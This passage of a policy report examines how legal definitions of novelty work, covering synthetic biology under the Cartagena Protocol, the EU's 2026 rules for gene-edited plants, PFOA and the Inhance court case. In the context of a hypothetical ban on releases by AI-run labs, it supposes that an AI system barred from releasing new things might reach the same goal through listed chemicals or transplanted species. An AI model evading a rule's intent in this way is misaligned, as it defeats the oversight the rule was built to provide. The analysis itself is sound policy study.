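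The test is still useful. If a developer has to declare each edit and supply a sample, an inspector can trace that variety through the food chain, and an unusual combination of several edits is much stronger evidence than one. But the inspector depends on the developer to declare the edits honestly. A verifier that controls an AI system's laboratory equipment would be better placed, because it could record which enzymes and DNA the system used. An outsider who found a plant after it had left the building would have the same difficulty as the official laboratories.

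### How governments have treated gene editing

The Protocol's parties have never collectively decided whether a small edit creates an LMO, so each party, including Japan, Brazil and the EU, interprets the treaty's definition for itself. Japan decided in 2019 that an edited organism is not an LMO if it contains no DNA or RNA processed outside a cell, though the government expects developers to inform it. In 2021, under this policy, a Japanese company began selling a tomato edited to contain more of the amino acid GABA. Brazil has decided case by case since 2018, and generally does not regulate edited plants as GMOs if they contain no inserted recombinant DNA. The EU treated the same kinds of plants as GMOs under the 2018 ruling.

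The wider argument has been about synthetic biology, which includes building genomes from scratch and, in some accounts, gene editing. In 2014 the Convention's parties set up an expert group. Third World Network, a campaign group that favours strict regulation, says the expert group's tasks included finding out whether LMOs from synthetic biology fall under the Protocol.

In 2016, the parties noted the experts' conclusion that organisms made with current synthetic biology, or still in early research, are "similar to" LMOs as the Protocol defines them. The decision is on the *synthetic biology* page of InforMEA, a UN portal for environmental treaties. "Similar to" is weaker than "are", and an exporter could not tell from it whether to send a notification.

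The same decision gave a working definition of synthetic biology as "a further development and new dimension of modern biotechnology" that speeds up the design and modification of living things. The parties considered this a useful starting point for discussion, but it has not become a workable trigger. A new expert group that met in 2026 had trouble even choosing examples to analyse because it was unclear which applications met the definition, according to its report for the CBD (2026).

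The parties agreed more on gene drives. A gene drive is a genetic element that passes to more than the usual half of an organism's offspring, so it can spread through a wild population. In 2018 the parties recognised that organisms with gene drives could have harmful effects, and that research and analysis were needed before anyone considered releasing them, according to the text published by InforMEA. This position is based on the organisms' ability to spread, which makes a mistake hard to reverse, so it does not depend on deciding what is new.

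Some governments argue that the Convention needs no separate work on synthetic biology because the Protocol already provides for risk assessment of LMOs. Third World Network replies that many applications involve more than LMOs, and that monitoring new technology also raises social and ethical questions. Its stronger argument is that scientists developed most risk assessment methods for crops, while LMOs now include many more species and traits. A modified insect that can fly across a border needs a very different assessment from a field of modified maize, even though both meet the definition of an LMO.

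### The Yerevan meeting

These disagreements went to the Convention's seventeenth conference, in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. Government delegates had met in Nairobi that summer to prepare a draft decision, published as CBD's *Synthetic biology* (2026). They bracketed the passages they could not agree on. One option would have created another expert group, with artificial intelligence and computational biology among its possible subjects. The alternative was to state that no new group was necessary for now. Delegates also disagreed about whether to "urge" or "remind" countries to take a precautionary approach, and about regular monitoring of new technology.

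One bracketed paragraph acknowledged that there was no clear method for identifying the latest developments and assessing their effects on biodiversity. The draft also included an unbracketed plan to review all work on synthetic biology under the Convention and its protocols since 2010. The review would reach the Convention's scientific advisers before its nineteenth conference. The eighteenth is due in Ecuador in 2028, so any new approach based on the review is unlikely before about 2030.

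Down To Earth's *Yerevan Pathway* reports that the Yerevan conference adopted decisions on synthetic biology and on the risk assessment of LMOs, but it gives no details of either. The synthetic biology decision cannot change the Protocol's definition of an LMO. That would take a formal amendment by the Protocol's own parties, and the amendment would bind only the countries that ratified it.

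## New as beyond what breeding could produce: the EU's numerical test of 2026

While the Cartagena Protocol's parties were still disagreeing about gene editing, the EU wrote a numerical test for it. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026), an edited plant counts as equivalent to an ordinary one if its genetic changes stay within set limits on type, size and number. A plant that passes is exempt from the GMO rules that the 2018 ruling had applied to gene editing, and officials do not assess its risks before its release. The Regulation is a close model for a release ban without a reviewer, because its definition almost entirely determines which plants are exempt.

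The Regulation covers what it calls NGT plants, which are made with two new genomic techniques. Targeted mutagenesis changes the DNA at chosen places, and cisgenesis inserts DNA from the same species or from one that breeders can cross with it. A plant with a bacterial gene therefore stays under the ordinary GMO rules. Edited animals, fungi and microorganisms also stay under those rules, because legislators thought too little was known about them.

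### What Annex I allows

Annex I sets the limits for "category 1", the exempt class. Targeted mutagenesis may substitute or insert up to 20 nucleotides (DNA letters) at a time, and may delete any number. A protein-coding sequence may contain at most three of these changes. Changes in regulatory sequences and in introns (the parts of a gene that the cell cuts out before it makes the protein) do not count towards the three.

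Cisgenesis may insert a continuous stretch of DNA from the breeders' gene pool, or replace some of the plant's own DNA with such a stretch. It may also invert or move a continuous stretch of the plant's own DNA. Each change must either leave the plant's existing genes uninterrupted or produce a combination of sequences that already occurs in the gene pool. This condition excludes plants with newly rearranged genes, which the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) thinks can carry new hazards.

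The two kinds of change together may not exceed 20 "per monoploid genome", meaning per basic set of chromosomes.

Annex II also excludes a plant from category 1 if its developer intended the changes to make it tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticidal substance. The reasons given in the recitals concern harm rather than newness: herbicide-tolerant crops can lead to resistant weeds or heavier spraying, however they were bred, and insecticidal traits can harm pollinators.

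NGT plants that fail any of these conditions go into category 2 and still need authorisation under GMO law, with some adjustments.

### The test as a program

The pseudocode below lists the conditions in order. SEQ marks a condition that a program can check by comparing the plant's genome with its parent's, if the program also has a map of the genes. POOL marks one that needs a catalogue of the breeders' gene pool, and AIM marks one that depends on the developer's purpose.

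```
CATEGORY_1(plant, parent):

  if leftover DNA from outside the gene pool remains    [POOL]
      return NO

  for each change made by targeted mutagenesis:
      if it inserts or substitutes over 20 letters      [SEQ]
          return NO

  for each protein-coding sequence:
      if it contains more than 3 of those changes       [SEQ]
          return NO

  for each change made by cisgenesis:
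      if it adds DNA that is not a continuous
         stretch from the gene pool                     [POOL]
          return NO
      if it interrupts a gene                           [SEQ]
         and the result is not in the gene pool         [POOL]
          return NO

  if changes per monoploid genome exceed 20             [SEQ]
      return NO

  if an intended trait is on the excluded list          [AIM]
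      return NO

  return YES
```

Checking even the SEQ conditions requires some information from the laboratory, because Annex I counts only the changes that the techniques introduced, while a comparison of two genomes also shows mutations that arose by chance.

Three invented plants show how the test works. The first is a barley whose breeder deletes 11 letters from MLO, a gene that powdery mildew exploits, and inserts a 4,000-letter resistance gene from wild barley between two existing genes. The test allows deletions of any length. The insertion far exceeds the 20-letter limit, but it qualifies as cisgenesis because breeders can cross the two barleys and the new gene is an exact copy. With two changes and no excluded trait, the plant passes.

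The second is a tomato with four single-letter changes in the coding sequence of one gene, and it fails by one edit. If the breeder left out one change, or made it in an intron instead, the tomato would pass. The same four changes might also pass if they were counted differently, because Annex I does not specify when neighbouring changes count as one. If the four letters lie within a stretch of 15, a program could describe the result as four substitutions of one letter or as one substitution of 15 letters, which is within the limits.

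The third is a bread wheat. It is hexaploid, meaning it has six sets of chromosomes, made up of two copies each of three related genomes, A, B and D. The breeder makes 24 edits at unrelated places, eight in each genome, and each edit is on both copies. Whether this plant passes depends on what "per monoploid genome" means.

The phrase appears in the Council of the European Union's *Common position of Sweden, Estonia, Denmark, Ireland, Portugal and the Netherlands* (2023). Those governments wanted the same edit to count once, even if a breeder had to repeat it in the matching genes of several genomes. The 24 edits in this wheat do not match, so each would presumably count separately, putting the wheat over the limit. But according to a recital in the final Regulation, the limit should be proportionate to the number of genome copies. If that means 20 for each of the six sets, the limit is 120,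 and the wheat passes with 48 altered sites when both copies count.

If the breeder had instead disabled the same eight genes in all three genomes, the wheat would pass under either method, because the first method would count only eight changes. The program would still need a rule for when two edits count as the same. For example, CRISPR might remove two letters from a gene in genome A and seven from its counterpart in genome B, with the same effect on the plant.

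### How officials verify a plant

A developer needs official confirmation of the test result before it can start selling. Before a field trial, it must send a verification request to a national authority, which has 30 working days to prepare a report. Other member states and the European Commission then have 20 days to object. If none of them objects, the authority issues its decision within ten working days; otherwise, the Commission prepares the decision after consulting EFSA.

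A developer that has not already obtained a declaration through a field trial applies to EFSA before marketing its product. The developer supplies DNA sequence information, describes the techniques it used and declares that it intended no excluded trait, with scientific evidence linking the edits to the intended traits. EFSA then has 30 working days to state whether the plant meets the conditions, and the Commission has another 30 to prepare a decision.

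Approved plants go into a public database, and their seed must carry the label "NGT-1". But the developer can ask officials to keep DNA sequence information confidential if publishing it would significantly harm the developer's interests. Outsiders may therefore know that a plant passed the test but be unable to repeat it, much as they cannot search the confidential part of the TSCA Inventory.

Offspring from conventional crosses between category 1 plants keep the status without another check. Two parents with 20 edits each could therefore have offspring with up to 40. If a developer edits a category 1 plant again, the new plant needs verification, but Annex I does not specify whether edits inherited from the parent count toward the limit of 20. If they do not, a developer could accumulate many more than 20 edits by making up to 20 at a time.

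### The breeders' gene pool as a baseline

The baseline for cisgenesis is the "gene pool for conventional breeding purposes", which the European Parliament and Council define as all the genetic information available in a species and in any other species with which breeders can cross it. Crosses made with advanced methods count, such as growing a hybrid embryo in a dish when it would die in the seed, multiplying a plant's chromosome sets, or using a third species as a bridge between two that do not cross directly. Wheat's gene pool includes rye's genes because breeders have already crossed the two to make triticale.

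This baseline contains whatever breeders could use. For example, a resistance gene in a wild grass is part of wheat's gene pool if some sequence of crosses could bring it into wheat, even if no wheat plant has ever had it. The pool has no cut-off date, so it grows when botanists discover a wild relative or breeders find a way to make a difficult cross.

No complete catalogue of the gene pool exists. The European Commission's *Rationale for the equivalence criteria in Annex I* (2023), a technical paper, acknowledges that a large proportion of plant genetic diversity remains uncharacterised. This gap matters little when a developer copies a gene from a plant in its greenhouse, because one matching sequence proves that the gene is in the pool, provided that the two species can be crossed. It matters more when a laboratory finds an unexplained fragment of DNA, which may be left over from a bacterial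 tool used in editing or may come from a relative that nobody has sequenced. Failing to find a match does not prove that the fragment came from outside the pool.

DNA from within the gene pool is not always safe either. In the 1960s American breeders used a wild relative to produce the Lenape potato, which growers had to give up because its tubers contained too much of the potato's natural toxins. EU novel-food law would give some protection in such a case, because it can apply to a category 1 plant if the edits significantly change its composition.

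### Where the numbers came from

The Commission proposed the test in July 2023 and explained the numbers in its technical paper that October. Commission staff reviewed 90 studies of natural variation and conventional breeding, including random mutagenesis, to find out which types of genetic change occur, how large they are and how many one plant typically has.

The studies clearly supported allowing deletions of any length. Most deletions were under 50 DNA letters, but irradiated plants had also lost stretches of several hundred thousand.

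The case for 20 inserted letters is weaker. Insertions of more or less random DNA were usually under ten letters, though some reached about 50. The Commission also relied on its Joint Research Centre, which calculated that a random sequence becomes unique in a crop's genome at 19 to 21 letters. According to the paper, a shorter sequence may already occur elsewhere in the genome and so be part of natural diversity.

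A rough calculation shows how little this supports a limit as high as 20. Rice has about 400 million letters of DNA, which a program can read on either strand. If the letters were random, a given sequence of k letters would occur about

2 × 400,000,000 ÷ 4ᵏ

times. That is about three times for a sequence of 14 letters, but only 0.0007 times for one of 20. Real genomes contain many repeats, so the figures are approximate, but most designed 20-letter sequences would probably be new to rice.

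For consistency, the Commission chose the same limit for substitutions, because a substitution amounts to a deletion followed by an insertion. Its own review had found that substitutions typically affect only one or a few neighbouring letters.

The limit of 20 changes per plant did not come directly from the data either, since viable plants in the studies typically had 30 to 100 mutations, depending on the species and treatment. The Commission chose a lower number because breeders would struggle to obtain particular combinations of changes, even if the total was ordinary. It wanted to keep complex designs out of category 1, but the paper does not show why the limit should be 20 rather than 15 or 25.

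Parliament and Council reached a provisional deal in December 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* (2026). The test had changed in several ways by the time they adopted the Regulation in June 2026.

| Point | 2023 proposal | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on all changes | 20 per plant | 20 per monoploid genome |
| Limit within one gene | None | Three changes by targeted mutagenesis per protein-coding sequence |
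| Changes that count | Those at the target and at similar sites that software can predict | Those that the techniques introduced |
| Inserting DNA from the gene pool | Only at a targeted site | At any site, with conditions on interrupting genes |
| Excluded traits | None | Herbicide tolerance and known insecticidal substances |

The six governments gave the most detailed reasons for the first change. To make a recessive trait appear, a breeder often has to disable every version of a gene. That takes one edit in diploid rice (two sets of chromosomes), two in durum wheat (four sets) and three in bread wheat. With a flat limit of 20, a breeder could make 20 such changes in rice but only six in bread wheat. The governments also pointed out that plants with more sets of chromosomes tolerate more mutations, and cited mutation densities in treated wheat up to ten times those in barley.

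The recitals call for a limit per coding sequence but do not explain why it is three.

### The dispute over the thresholds

Critics mainly object that the test measures how much DNA has changed but not what the change does. Testbiotech, a campaign group, argues that the sites and functions of the altered genes matter more than the type and number of mutations. *The European Commission's Regulatory Proposal on New Genomic Techniques in Plants* (2025) extends the point by comparing mutation to a lottery. Every draw produces some set of numbers, but any particular set is unlikely. Similarly, an irradiated plant may have 60 mutations somewhere in its genome, but breeders could wait indefinitely for 20 particular ones.

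The analogy is right about mutation but leaves out much of what breeders do. By the estimate in the previous section, one particular single-letter change arises in about one wheat plant per 86 hectares. Two particular changes would arise together in one plant about once in 80 years across the world's roughly 220 million hectares of wheat. But a breeder who has two plants, each with one of the changes, does not need to wait for that and can cross them and look for offspring with both.

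Crossing works much less well when the changes are close together, because chromosomes rarely exchange DNA within a single gene. The 2025 critique pointed out that the original proposal had no rule on spacing. A developer could put 20 insertions of 20 letters each into one gene, separated by single original letters, and so add 400 letters of its own. Counting the letters in between, that is enough for about 140 amino acids, or an entire small protein. The final text's limit of three per coding sequence lowers the maximum to 60 designed letters, or about 20 amino acids. This addresses much of the objection, although 20 well-chosen amino acids can still change what a protein does.

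Other examples in the critique still apply after the amendment. Researchers have inserted 18 letters of DNA into rice to add a tag of six identical amino acids to a protein, so that they can track or purify the protein. Conventional breeders would have almost no chance of producing the tag, because it has no visible effect to select for, but the rice would pass because the tag counts as a single small insertion. The limit of three does not apply to regulatory sequences. The binding sites that help switch genes on and off are only about six to ten letters long, so a developer could insert up to 20 of them and greatly change when and where a gene is active.

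The critique also covers artificial intelligence, which can propose proteins and regulatory sequences that have not evolved. A single permitted insertion of 20 letters has 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible sequences. The Commission's literature describes insertions that arise by chance. A design program would search for the sequence with the strongest effect, so the record of random mutations is a much poorer guide to what it would find.

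The Commission's own evidence partly supports each side. Researchers who wanted a tomato with more GABA, like the edited one now on sale in Japan, screened about 4,500 chemically mutated lines without finding the mutation they needed. But in bread wheat, after scientists used CRISPR to disable all three versions of the MLO gene, others got the same result by finding separate random mutations and crossing the plants. "Could be produced by breeding" may thus mean that breeders could do it in a few years, or only that it is genetically possible, and Annex I is much closer to the second meaning.

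A separate argument concerns risk. ANSES (2024), the French food safety agency, found no scientific justification for assuming that plants with similar types, sizes and numbers of changes have similar risks. It also objected to allowing unlimited deletions and inversions, and to ignoring unintended changes away from the target. The European Parliament asked EFSA to assess this analysis, and EFSA's *Scientific opinion on the ANSES analysis of Annex I* (July 2024) disagreed with it. The opinion concluded that plants with these types and numbers of changes already arise from spontaneous mutation or random mutagenesis, and that treating category 1 plants as equivalent in potential risk was scientifically justified.

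Plant geneticists can add that ordinary varieties differ from one another far more than Annex I allows. One comparison in the Commission's review found over a million single-letter DNA differences between soybean varieties, compared with fewer than 100 substitutions in irradiated plants. This is a good reply to the claim that 20 edits are dangerous simply because of their number. It doesn't answer the objection about function, since most of those million differences probably do very little, while a developer chooses edits for their effect.

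EFSA's position is reasonable as a comparison of techniques, because conventional breeders can also produce harmful plants and do so without GMO review. The comparison is less reassuring for a release ban, which would need to stop dangerous designs from an AI system that may be looking for them. The typical risk of an edited plant is a poor guide to the risk of the most harmful plant within the limits.

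Few plants would fail the test. Bohle, Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Where does the EU-path on new genomic techniques lead us?*, applied the 2023 criteria to plants that developers were preparing to commercialise and put 94 per cent of the affected plants in category 1. Excluding herbicide-tolerant and insecticidal plants has probably reduced that share.

### Canada's test of new traits

Canada's test is instead whether a plant has a new trait. Under its Seeds Regulations, a developer must get authorisation before releasing a plant if any of its traits is not substantially equivalent, in use and safety, to those of the same crop already grown in Canada. A plant can meet this definition whether its developer used gene editing, radiation or ordinary crossing.

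In the 1990s, for example, Canadian officials reviewed an oilseed rape whose chemically induced mutations made it tolerant of a group of herbicides. EU law would have exempted the same plant from GMO authorisation because of how the mutations were produced. The Canadian officials also reviewed the Cibus oilseed rape, without needing to settle whether its mutation came from editing or from chance.

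This approach addresses the critics' complaint about function. Review depends on whether the changes create a new trait, so a plant with one edited DNA letter can come under review when a plant with a hundred changes need not. But Canada's identity rule (S in the schema) also depends on safety, which a release ban is meant to avoid judging. A verifier would have to predict a plant's traits from its DNA, or someone would have to grow the plant first. Annex I is much easier to automate because it doesn't require anyone to assess safety or traits.

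The two laws overlap on herbicide tolerance, which Canada treats as a possible new trait and the EU excludes from category 1.

### What the EU still has to decide

The Regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will not apply until 17 July 2028. The European Commission says edited plants remain under the existing GMO rules until then.

The European Commission must first adopt detailed rules on what developers have to submit and how officials verify category 1 plants. Its *Implementation Strategy for Regulation (EU) 2026/1388* calls a common understanding of the Annex I criteria essential, so these rules are the obvious place to settle how to count edits in wheat. The Commission invited evidence from 31 August to 28 September 2026. It plans to publish a draft for comment in the second quarter of 2027 and adopt the rules in the first quarter of 2028. A separate act on applications for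 category 2 plants should follow a similar timetable. EFSA also has until July 2028 to publish guidance, which may cover how to show that no foreign DNA remains in a plant.

The Commission can also change the numbers in Annex I without a new law. It must publish a review of the scientific literature showing that the criteria no longer reflect what nature or conventional breeding can produce, and that plants meeting the new criteria would still have similar potential risks. Parliament or Council can block the change, normally within two months.

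## Old substances and organisms in new uses and places

The EU's test for edited plants, like most of the definitions so far, classifies a thing by its make-up or origin. A release ban built on such a definition depends on an argument with three premises:

1. Existing things, released on an ordinary scale, do harm that people know about and can tolerate.
2. Catastrophic harms that nobody foresees come mainly from new things.
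3. The definition catches the new things.

If all three hold, the ban prevents most unforeseen catastrophes and a verifier never has to predict harm. The hard cases in earlier sections mostly concern whether a definition covers what it should. The premises about harm are weak for a different reason: a familiar thing can do new kinds of damage when people release more of it, move it or use it for something else.

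### PFOA as an existing chemical

Perfluorooctanoic acid (PFOA) is one of the PFAS, a large group of fluorinated chemicals that break down extremely slowly. DuPont began using it in 1951 to make Teflon, so it was already in commerce when Congress passed TSCA, and it entered the Inventory without review.

By 1984 DuPont knew that PFOA had reached tap water near its plant in West Virginia. In 2005 the company agreed to pay $10.25 million to settle EPA's claims that it had failed to report what it knew about the chemical. In 2006 EPA asked eight companies to voluntarily stop making and using PFOA by 2015. The first national limit on PFOA in drinking water, four parts per trillion, came in April 2024, 73 years after DuPont started using the chemical and 48 years after TSCA became law.

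By then almost all Americans had been exposed. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found PFOA in more than 98 per cent of the blood samples it tested in 2003 and 2004, at an average of about 4 micrograms per litre. Among some 69,000 people who lived near the West Virginia plant, the median was about 28 micrograms per litre. In 2012, epidemiologists appointed under a legal settlement concluded that PFOA was probably linked to six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer.

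The law on contaminated sites was also slow to cover PFOA fully. Until 2024 EPA treated it under the Superfund law only as a "pollutant or contaminant", which often left the public to pay for cleanup, according to Crowell & Moring's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Designation of PFOA and PFOS as CERCLA Hazardous Substances*. EPA then designated it a hazardous substance, and a federal appeals court upheld that designation in August 2026. The drinking-water limit is less secure. In March 2026 the White House was reviewing a draft proposal to give water suppliers more time to comply, McGuireWoods' *Contaminants Compass* (2026) reported.

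PFOA is a counterexample to the premise that the harms of existing things are known and tolerable. It was on the Inventory for decades while officials knew little about it and most exposed people knew nothing. The legal scholar Rachel Rothschild (2023), in *Unreasonable Risk*, writes that the vast majority of the hundreds of chemicals Americans encounter every day have never been tested for safety.

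A weaker version of the premise still holds. If factories already release thousands of tonnes of a chemical, one more tonne probably changes the world very little, whether or not the chemical is safe. Similarly, the releases that a ban permits would resemble existing ones as long as the quantity, place and use also stay much the same, but they could still be harmful.

### Pathogens and transplanted species

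In 1977 an influenza virus that had been absent from people for about twenty years reappeared in China and the Soviet Union and spread around the world. Its genes closely matched those of strains from around 1950, so many virologists suspect that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. The population had lost much of its immunity by then, and the virus mainly infected people too young to have been exposed to it before.

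A program comparing genomes would have classed that virus as existing. Drafters could cover it by putting it on the list of known dangers that a release ban needs anyway. They would have more trouble with organisms that do little harm where they already live but a lot elsewhere.

Australian officials released cane toads in Queensland in 1935 to eat beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toads had already been used for this in Puerto Rico and Hawaii. In Australia they did little to control the beetles, but they spread across the north of the country and poisoned native predators that tried to eat them. Chestnut blight, a fungus that Asian chestnut trees largely tolerate, reached the United States on imported trees around 1900 and killed billions of American chestnuts. IPBES, an intergovernmental body that assesses research on biodiversity, estimated in 2023 that invasive species cost the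 world more than $423 billion in 2019.

The Cartagena Protocol would not cover the toads or the fungus, because nobody had modified them. EPA's rules for microorganisms would not class the fungus as new either, because nobody had given it genes from another genus. A ban that copied EPA's rule would let an AI-run laboratory release any wild microbe it collected, including one that no scientist had described.

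New Zealand has a definition that does take account of place. Under its Hazardous Substances and New Organisms Act of 1996, an organism is new if its species was not present in the country immediately before 29 July 1998. The baseline is therefore a set of species in one territory on one date. Even this is too coarse for some purposes. Stoats have lived in New Zealand since the 1880s, so they are not new under the Act, but a pair released on a small island with no stoats could destroy its ground-nesting birds. (Other New Zealand laws restrict moving them.)

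### Where unforeseen catastrophes come from

The history of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) best supports the premise about new things. Chemists introduced these gases around 1930 as refrigerants to replace ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which had poisoned people when they leaked. CFCs were non-flammable and had very low toxicity, and nobody warned that they could damage the ozone layer until 1974. A ban on new chemicals in 1930 would have prevented the damage without anyone having to understand the upper atmosphere.

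The same history shows how much the cut-off date matters. If the ban had been written in 1970 and had exempted everything already in commerce, it would have exempted CFCs, and factories could have kept increasing production. No cut-off date would have covered carbon dioxide, because people have always released it and the damage comes from the amount.

These cases are too few to establish what share of catastrophes begins with something new. New things plausibly carry more uncertainty per tonne, since nobody has experience with them. But a release ban would also change what an AI system does. A system that cannot release a new pesticide may try to reach the same goal with listed chemicals in unusual amounts, or with a predatory insect from another continent. Past accidents mostly involved people using familiar things in familiar ways, so they would then be a poor guide to what the permitted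 releases could do.

### Huber's case against stricter rules for new things

A separate objection is that blocking new things can keep more dangerous old ones in use. Peter Huber, a lawyer and engineer, made this argument about American law in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation* (1983), with TSCA among his examples.

Huber distinguished between how the law regulates old and new risks. A company can continue an activity that poses an old risk until an agency has gathered enough evidence to justify a standard, and the law usually limits how much that standard may cost. For a new risk, the company must first get permission, which the agency can refuse simply because it does not know enough. The company also pays for the tests and bears the cost of delay. If testing a pesticide costs $20 million and the maker expects to earn only $19 million from it, the maker will not submit it for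 review, even if it is safe.

He thought Congress preferred this arrangement because people complain when a regulator takes away a product they use, but they do not know about a product that never reached them.

Blocking a new product can reduce safety because most new products replace old ones. The US Food and Drug Administration had banned a plastic bottle because traces of a carcinogen leached into the drink. Huber pointed out that pressurised glass bottles sometimes exploded, injuring tens of thousands of people a year, and that the agency had no power to compare the two. He wanted a single agency to regulate competing products, such as all sources of electric power, and to judge each new one against what it would replace.

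The contrast he described still exists in TSCA. EPA ignores costs when it reviews a new chemical but must consider them when it writes rules for an old one, and those rules are hard to defend in court. In 1991 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned most of EPA's ban on asbestos. National Law Review's *Recent Federal Developments for October 2026* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the same court vacated EPA's 2024 restrictions on methylene chloride, a solvent whose fumes have killed dozens of workers. If a release ban had no list of known dangers, an AI-run plant could make methylene chloride but could not release a safer solvent that the AI designed.

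Several replies weaken the argument without refuting it. In *Risk, Courts, and Agencies* (1990), Clayton Gillette and James Krier examined Huber's broader claim that newer technology is generally safer. They noted that his comparisons were based on deaths and illness, but that the public also cares about other features of a risk, and that it matters who bears it. They mainly disputed the proposal, which Huber developed in later work, that courts should defer more to expert agencies, arguing that critics of the courts had not shown that agencies would do better.

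Another reply is that the double standard does harm, but because the law is too lenient towards old things. In *Struggling for Context*, Craig Oren (2016) reviews a book by Richard Revesz and Jack Lienke about the US Clean Air Act, which in 1970 exempted existing power stations from national emissions standards. Revesz and Lienke argue that the exemption encouraged owners to keep old stations running. Huber predicted this effect, but a legislature could also remove it by tightening the rules for old stations.

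For a release ban, CFCs are the most serious counterexample to Huber's remedy. They would easily have passed his comparison with the refrigerants they replaced, because no one knew to include the ozone layer. New products may be safer on average even if a few are disastrous, and a release ban is meant to stop those few. A ban would also be less burdensome than the laws Huber criticised as long as it applied only to AI systems, because a company with human managers could take the AI-designed solvent through EPA's ordinary review. If AI systems came to run most factories, that route would matter less and Huber's objection would become much stronger.

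### How the law extends newness to uses

TSCA has a way to bring an existing chemical back under review. EPA can designate a "significant new use" of it by rule. The statute tells the agency to consider four factors:

- how much of the chemical companies are likely to make and process
- how far the use changes the type or form of people's exposure, or the environment's
- how far the use increases the size and duration of that exposure
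- how companies are likely to make, process, distribute and dispose of the chemical.

The factors have no numerical thresholds, so EPA decides how much each one counts. It then publishes a proposed rule and invites comments. Companies that already use the chemical in the way described can say so in their comments, because EPA does not normally designate ongoing uses as new. After the final rule, any company that wants to start the designated use must go through the same notice and review as for a new chemical.

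EPA writes many of these rules after reviewing a new chemical. An order issued after such a review binds only the company that filed the notice, so EPA writes a rule to hold later makers to similar limits. It has continued to do this for chemicals that recently completed review, according to Duvall and colleagues. Mondaq reports that a draft bill published in the House in January 2026 would let EPA use such rules in place of orders.

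Since 2024 the fee for a notice has been $37,000, or $6,480 for a small business. EPA's authority to charge fees was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it. The company also has to prepare the dossier and wait for the review. Its biggest risk is that EPA may restrict or prohibit the use.

EU novel-food law has a similar effect but works the opposite way, by allowing an authorised food only in the uses on the Union list. A company that wants to put the food in another product, or to use more of it, needs an extension. Chia seeds were first authorised in 2009, for bread containing up to 5 per cent chia. In 2013 the European Commission extended the authorisation to other foods, including breakfast cereals containing up to 10 per cent.

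The European approach is much closer to what a release ban needs. It is practical for chia because the seeds started with no permitted uses and officials recorded each use as they permitted it. No comparable record exists for most chemicals that companies were already using in 1976.

### The Inhance case

A dispute over plastic containers showed what happens when a regulator tries to identify new uses without such a record. Inhance Technologies, a Texas company, has treated plastic containers with fluorine since 1983 to create a barrier that keeps the contents in and other substances out. The treatment also produces PFAS, including PFOA, as unintended by-products. These can leach into the contents, such as fertiliser or condiments, according to Ellie Borst (2026), in *DC Circuit dismisses case for fast-tracked PFAS review*.

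EPA proposed a significant new use rule for long-chain PFAS in January 2015 and made it final in July 2020. The rule covered uses that were not ongoing. EPA listed industries that the rule might affect, including carpet mills and oil refineries, but not companies that fluorinate plastic. Inhance did not report its process as an ongoing use, because neither the company nor EPA knew at the time that the process made PFAS.

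In late 2020 the campaign group Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER) reported PFAS in pesticides stored in Inhance's containers. EPA investigated and issued a notice of violation in March 2022, telling the company to change its process or stop any fluorination that created PFAS. Inhance did neither, and in December 2022 it filed two notices of significant new use while denying that the rule applied to it. The federal government sued the company in Pennsylvania that month.

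EPA responded to the notices with two orders on 1 December 2023. It found that PFOA and two other PFAS presented an unreasonable risk, and that six more might. Inhance had until 28 February 2024 to change the process or stop operating (Holland & Knight, 2024). The company said the orders would bankrupt it, and the Fifth Circuit suspended them within two weeks.

On 21 March 2024 the court vacated both orders. The parties disagreed over which of two dictionary meanings of "new" applied. Inhance argued that something is new if it has recently come into existence. EPA argued that something can also be new if it was not previously known, so that a significant new use was any use "not previously known to the EPA". Judge Cory Wilson (2024), in *Inhance Technologies, L.L.C. v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, agreed with Inhance and wrote that a forty-year-old process was not new "in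 any pertinent sense of the word".

He gave two main reasons. First, TSCA requires notice before a use begins, and its four factors refer to "projected" volumes and "reasonably anticipated" methods, which suggests that Congress had future uses in mind. Congress had provided a slower procedure for existing uses under section 6 of the Act, in which EPA must weigh costs and benefits. The second reason was fairness, because a company cannot report a use it does not know about, and the Constitution requires an agency to give fair notice of its rules before it punishes anyone for breaking them.

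The argument about fairness is strong, but the claim about what "new" must mean is less convincing, because under TSCA a chemical substance of any age is new if it is not on the Inventory. But Congress wrote that definition only for substances, so the court was free to read "new use" differently. Beveridge & Diamond's *What’s New?* notes that two of the three judges joined the opinion; the third agreed only with the result.

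EPA later dropped its lawsuit in Pennsylvania, where the court did not have to follow the Fifth Circuit, as a lawyer for the campaign groups points out in PEER's *EPA ditches forever chemicals suit*. The groups tried the slower procedure instead, petitioning EPA in April 2024 to ban three of the PFAS under section 6. EPA granted the petition in July, which committed it to start a proceeding but not to adopt a ban. The groups sued that month to make EPA act faster. A district court dismissed the case, holding that EPA had met any duty to act by publishing a request for comments. On 1 May 2026 an appeals court also ruled against the groups because they had not shown standing to sue, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility v. Zeldin* (2026).

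Inhance was still making up to 200 million containers a year in 2026, according to UA.News' *EPA оновило дані про виробництво PFOA і PFOS у США*, a Ukrainian summary of a report in *The Guardian*. The company says that PFOA is an impurity in the plastic and does not pass into the containers' contents. It also says that it has cut the PFOA level by 90 per cent and that outside assessments found no unreasonable risk. In September 2026 EPA removed from its website a statement that the United States had phased out making and importing PFOA. It did so after a complaint that took almost 11 months to resolve, according to PEER's *EPA Retracts Central Claim of PFAS Progress* (2026).

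### A baseline of uses

To decide whether a use is new, someone needs a record of earlier uses. Suppose A(x) is the set of uses of chemical x that were actually under way when EPA wrote its rule, and R(x) is the set that companies had reported. The two sides in the Inhance case were in effect proposing different tests for a use u:

Inhance: u is new ⇔ u is not in A(x)

EPA: u is new ⇔ u is not in R(x)

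Fluorination was in A but not in R, so it was new under EPA's test but old under the company's. A program could apply EPA's test because R is a list, but not the court's, because nobody has a complete list of A.

A release ban would therefore have to rely on reported uses, even though the Fifth Circuit rejected that reading of TSCA. Drafters could address much of the court's concern about fairness by publishing the list before the ban took effect and giving companies a long period to add to it. That would not have helped Inhance, which did not know that it had anything to report. Bergeson & Campbell reported that even after the ruling, when EPA granted the petition in July 2024, it still planned to ask for the number, location and uses of fluorinated containers in the country.

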